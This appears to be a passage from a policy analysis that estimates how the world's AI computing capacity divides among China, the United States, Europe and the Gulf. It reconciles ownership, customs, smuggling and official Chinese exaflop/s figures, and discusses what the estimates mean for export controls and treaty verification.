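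By this method, Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. The first share is 2.3 times the second, close to the gap in computing per megawatt between Abilene and Horinger. Both shares come from the same chip data, so an article could report either one.

Counting only five chip designers also understates China's total. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added nine more, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. Their chips add about 204,000 H100e to Huawei's 701,000, an increase of 29%.

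### Following the chips through customs

In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced another version of the supply method, which uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is three points below the 2025 figure of 75%, but this is not evidence of a decline because the methods differ.

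China's 10% is twice the 5% from the ownership data. Smuggling may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). It based this figure on two parallel estimates, one of how many chips left legitimate supply chains and one of how many were resold in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially.

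Customs records can reveal some of this trade because importing and exporting countries keep separate accounts. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since servers can also be recorded under different categories.

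Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total. Adding them would raise a 5% share to about 7.5%, so smuggling alone can't explain the 10% figure. The smaller Chinese chip designers and differences in the period covered may explain some of the rest.

### Europe and the Gulf

The customs estimate leaves a combined 18% for all countries other than the United States and China. If Europe has about 5%, the Gulf, Malaysia, Japan, India and the other countries share the remaining 13%.

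Europe 2031 based its European figure on a list of existing and announced AI sites of at least 10 MW, which it projects will total around 2 GW by the end of 2026. A rough check supports the 5%. If Epoch AI's 15.7 GW is 46% of the world's AI power capacity, the world has about 34 GW, and Europe's 2 GW would be 6% of that. The check assumes that Epoch AI's data covers the same share of the world's AI power capacity as of its AI computing capacity.

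The list may include announced sites that will never open, and it may miss AI chips in ordinary colocation buildings and plans that are not yet public. Europe's public supercomputers have little effect on the totals. JUPITER has about 23,500 H100 equivalents, while 5% of a world total of 20 million would be 1 million.

Export approvals are the best guide to the scale of capacity in the Gulf. The approvals for G42 and Humain cover a combined 70,000 GB300s, which would be 175,000 H100e, or 350,000 if each GB300 counts as two GPUs. Either figure is less than 2% of 20 million H100e. Other approved chips would add to this, but the Gulf's current share is probably a few percent at most.

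The region's planned capacity is far larger. Europe 2031 lists 5 GW for the UAE and three Saudi projects totaling 3.5 GW. Mixing such plans with operating sites can produce absurd rankings. Voronoi (2025), a chart-sharing site, hosted one that put the UAE second in the world with more than 23 million H100e, which exceeds Epoch AI's total for the whole world in January 2026. The same ranking gave the country around 188,000 chips, which would have to average over 120 H100e each. The computing figure evidently includes planned campuses.

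### Which precision Chinese officials use

China's government publishes national totals for "intelligent computing", its term for computing on AI chips. The table converts four of these totals into H100s, using the H100's 16-bit speed of 0.989 petaflop/s. That figure comes from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

| End of | Exaflop/s | Number format | Equivalent in H100s |
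|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 16 bits | 797,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 16 bits | 1,608,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Not stated | 1,903,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16 bits | 2,209,000 |

The June 2025 figure comes from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), a report by CAICT, a state research institute. The December figure comes from the National Data Administration. A vice minister of industry gave the March figure at a press conference, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The latest total appeared in a Xinhua report on the website of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026).

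The ministry almost certainly uses 16 bits too, because its March total falls between two totals with that format. The June 2026 report also gives growth of 177% over a year, and

788 × 2.77 ≈ 2,183,

which matches the new total. The different agencies therefore seem to be using one series.

The format matters just as much for a single region. Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflop/s, roughly 17% of the national total, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Depending on the format, this could mean:

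- 280,000 H100s at 16 bits
- 140,000 H100s at 8 bits
- 4.1 million H100s at their ordinary 32-bit speed of 67 teraflop/s

The 16-bit reading fits best. The 277 figure is 17.4% of December's 1,590 exaflop/s, which agrees with Trivium China's percentage without any conversion. Under the 32-bit reading, one region would have more AI computing than most estimates for all of China.

Site estimates are evidence against the 8-bit reading. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's Horinger campus at 81,000 H100e, but only two buildings, with 41,000 H100e, were running when Trivium China published its figure in May. VNET's campus had another 123,000. The two campuses together had 164,000 H100e, which is more than the whole region's total under the 8-bit reading and 59% of its total under the 16-bit reading.

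The official totals for Horinger New Area and Ulanqab, 143 and 172 exaflop/s, are therefore probably 16-bit figures too. Their sum equals the 315 exaflop/s that China Daily gave for all of Inner Mongolia in May, though the match may be a coincidence. It is unclear why Trivium China's figure is lower, but it may cover only AI computing or be older.

Local totals are also inconsistent. Lian (2026) gives 125 exaflop/s for the city of Hohhot, 96% of it for AI. That is less than the figure for the New Area, which is only part of the city. Differences in date could explain this, but local totals are too imprecise to establish how much computing capacity one campus has.

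### Targets on another scale

In its older targets, the Chinese government aimed for more than 300 exaflop/s of total computing in 2025. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the format as 32-bit numbers (FP32). AI computing was to make up 35% of the total, or 105 exaflop/s, according to a translation of the plan by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

Setting the 1,590 exaflop/s of December 2025 against the target of 105 would suggest that China had exceeded its goal fifteenfold. But an H100 is itself about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at ordinary 32-bit speed:

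105 × 0.989 / 0.067 ≈ 1,550 exaflop/s.

China may therefore have roughly met the target. The ratio varies from chip to chip, so the comparison can't establish this exactly.

CAICT appears to use both the 16-bit and 32-bit scales in the same report. It gives 788 exaflop/s for the country's AI computing and 215.5 exaflop/s for all computing in the eight national data center hubs. The second figure is probably 32-bit. If it were 16-bit, the hubs would have at most 27% of the country's AI computing, which is implausibly low given that Inner Mongolia, one of the eight, reached 17% a year later.

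Some totals are published without a stated number format. *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), from the provincial government, gives 65.51 exaflop/s of AI computing at the end of 2025. If that were a 32-bit figure, it would equal about 970 exaflop/s at 16 bits using the H100's ratio, or 61% of the national total. Jiangsu is therefore probably reporting 16-bit performance, which would make its share of the national total 4%.

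### The official total against chip supply

ChinaTalk's estimate gives an independent check on the national total, because it starts from chips instead of official reports.

| Where the chips came from | Median H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
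| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The official total should cover only chips in China, so the last row has to be excluded from the comparison. The other three rows add up to about 1.82 million H100e, which is between the official totals for December 2025 and March 2026.

The comparison works even though H100e uses 8-bit speeds, because most of these chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Huawei's 910C, for example, is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100 at either precision.

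The official total is therefore plausible, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to 1.36 million, and it is unknown whether operators report such chips to officials. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. Because the ranges are so wide, some of the agreement may be luck.

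The growth rate raises more doubt. Official capacity rose by 802 exaflop/s in the second half of 2025, equal to about 811,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Officials probably added centers they had not counted before, as Epoch AI did when its coverage jumped over the summer of 2026.

The increase in the first half of 2026 is easier to explain. The official total rose by 595 exaflop/s, or about 602,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Half of Huawei's expected output for the year is 440,000 H100e. Other Chinese designers would bring that to around 570,000 if their output kept the same ratio to Huawei's as before, and imports could supply the rest.

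China's official total probably includes idle chips in full, because it measures "scale", which means installed capacity. The National Data Administration applies the words "in use" to racks, of which it counted 13.73 million. The government's 2021 plan for data centers set a target of using only 60% of racks, according to Hanso. Later reports estimated that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused.

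Older chips presumably count at their rated speed for as long as they stay installed. ChinaTalk likewise includes A100s, a model from 2020, and doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. Both methods therefore measure how fast the hardware could run, and both totals could be well above the amount of computing that Chinese companies actually use.

### Location, owner and user

The same chips can count toward different countries' totals. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance uses in Norway are Norwegian by location, British by owner if Nscale owns them, and Chinese by user. At 2.5 H100e each, they add about 5,800 H100e to whichever country's total includes them.

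The choice makes a large difference to China's total:

| What counts as Chinese | Share of world AI computing |
|---|---|
| Chips that China-based companies bought legally | About 5% |
| Chips located in China | 9–10% |
| Chips located in China or rented abroad | About 14% |

The top row comes from Epoch AI's ownership data. In the middle row, the 10% is Epoch AI's customs estimate, and the 9% is ChinaTalk's 1.82 million H100e divided by the world total it uses, 20 million. Adding rented chips gives the 14%. The rows differ in date and method as well as definition, so only part of the increase is due to the change in definition.

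Data on users is the weakest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for only five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, and five is too few for national totals. ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented computing "the mother of all uncertainties". The largest variable is a cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance and Oracle, and ChinaTalk also added a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none gave a figure.

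ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use chips rented abroad for large training runs because signals take too long to travel there and back. This is unconvincing, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data within the site. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. If so, there is little reason to discount the rented chips for developers who can train on other data.

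Neither location nor ownership establishes who controls the chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the activities of companies headquartered in a country from activities on its territory, and warn that neither connection alone shows government control. For example, Malaysia can regulate the power supply of a campus in Johor, while the United States decides which chips the campus's tenants may import.

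### What this means for export controls

ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a credible figure for China's computing capacity to know whether its export controls work. The three definitions call for different kinds of enforcement because smuggling moves the chips, while renting changes only who uses them.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that US policymakers increasingly favor location verification, which helps regulators determine where a chip is. It cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate counts chips, not computing power. If they were all B200s, they would amount to more than a million H100 equivalents (H100e). Location verification could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not flag one that stayed legally in Malaysia while a Chinese company rented it.

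For rented chips, ChinaTalk recommends "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to identify their users. The US government proposed such a regulation in January 2024. ChinaTalk's median estimates put rented computing at more than twice the amount of smuggled computing, so controls that stop only smuggling would not affect the larger source.

Legal exports could quickly raise China's total. By exporting three million Nvidia H200s, the United States could give China more computing power in one year than China could produce itself until at least 2028, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. Counted as one H100 equivalent each, those chips would more than double China's official total as of June 2026.

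But chips that are sold aren't always in use. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They equal 27% of mainland China's official total in June. A researcher working from sales might already count them as Chinese computing.

### Checking an international agreement

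Proposals to limit AI by treaty face the same problem of unknown sites. If governments tracked chips, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, inspectors could compare the number of chips at a country's declared sites with the number it had bought or made. A large shortfall at the declared sites would suggest a hidden data center.

Current estimates are too wide to rule out a large hidden site. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China spans 1.3 million H100e, almost as much as all of Colossus 2, so a hidden site of nearly that size could fit within the uncertainty about this one source of chips. Tracking new chips from the factory would keep that uncertainty from growing, but inspectors would still have to find the chips already smuggled in.
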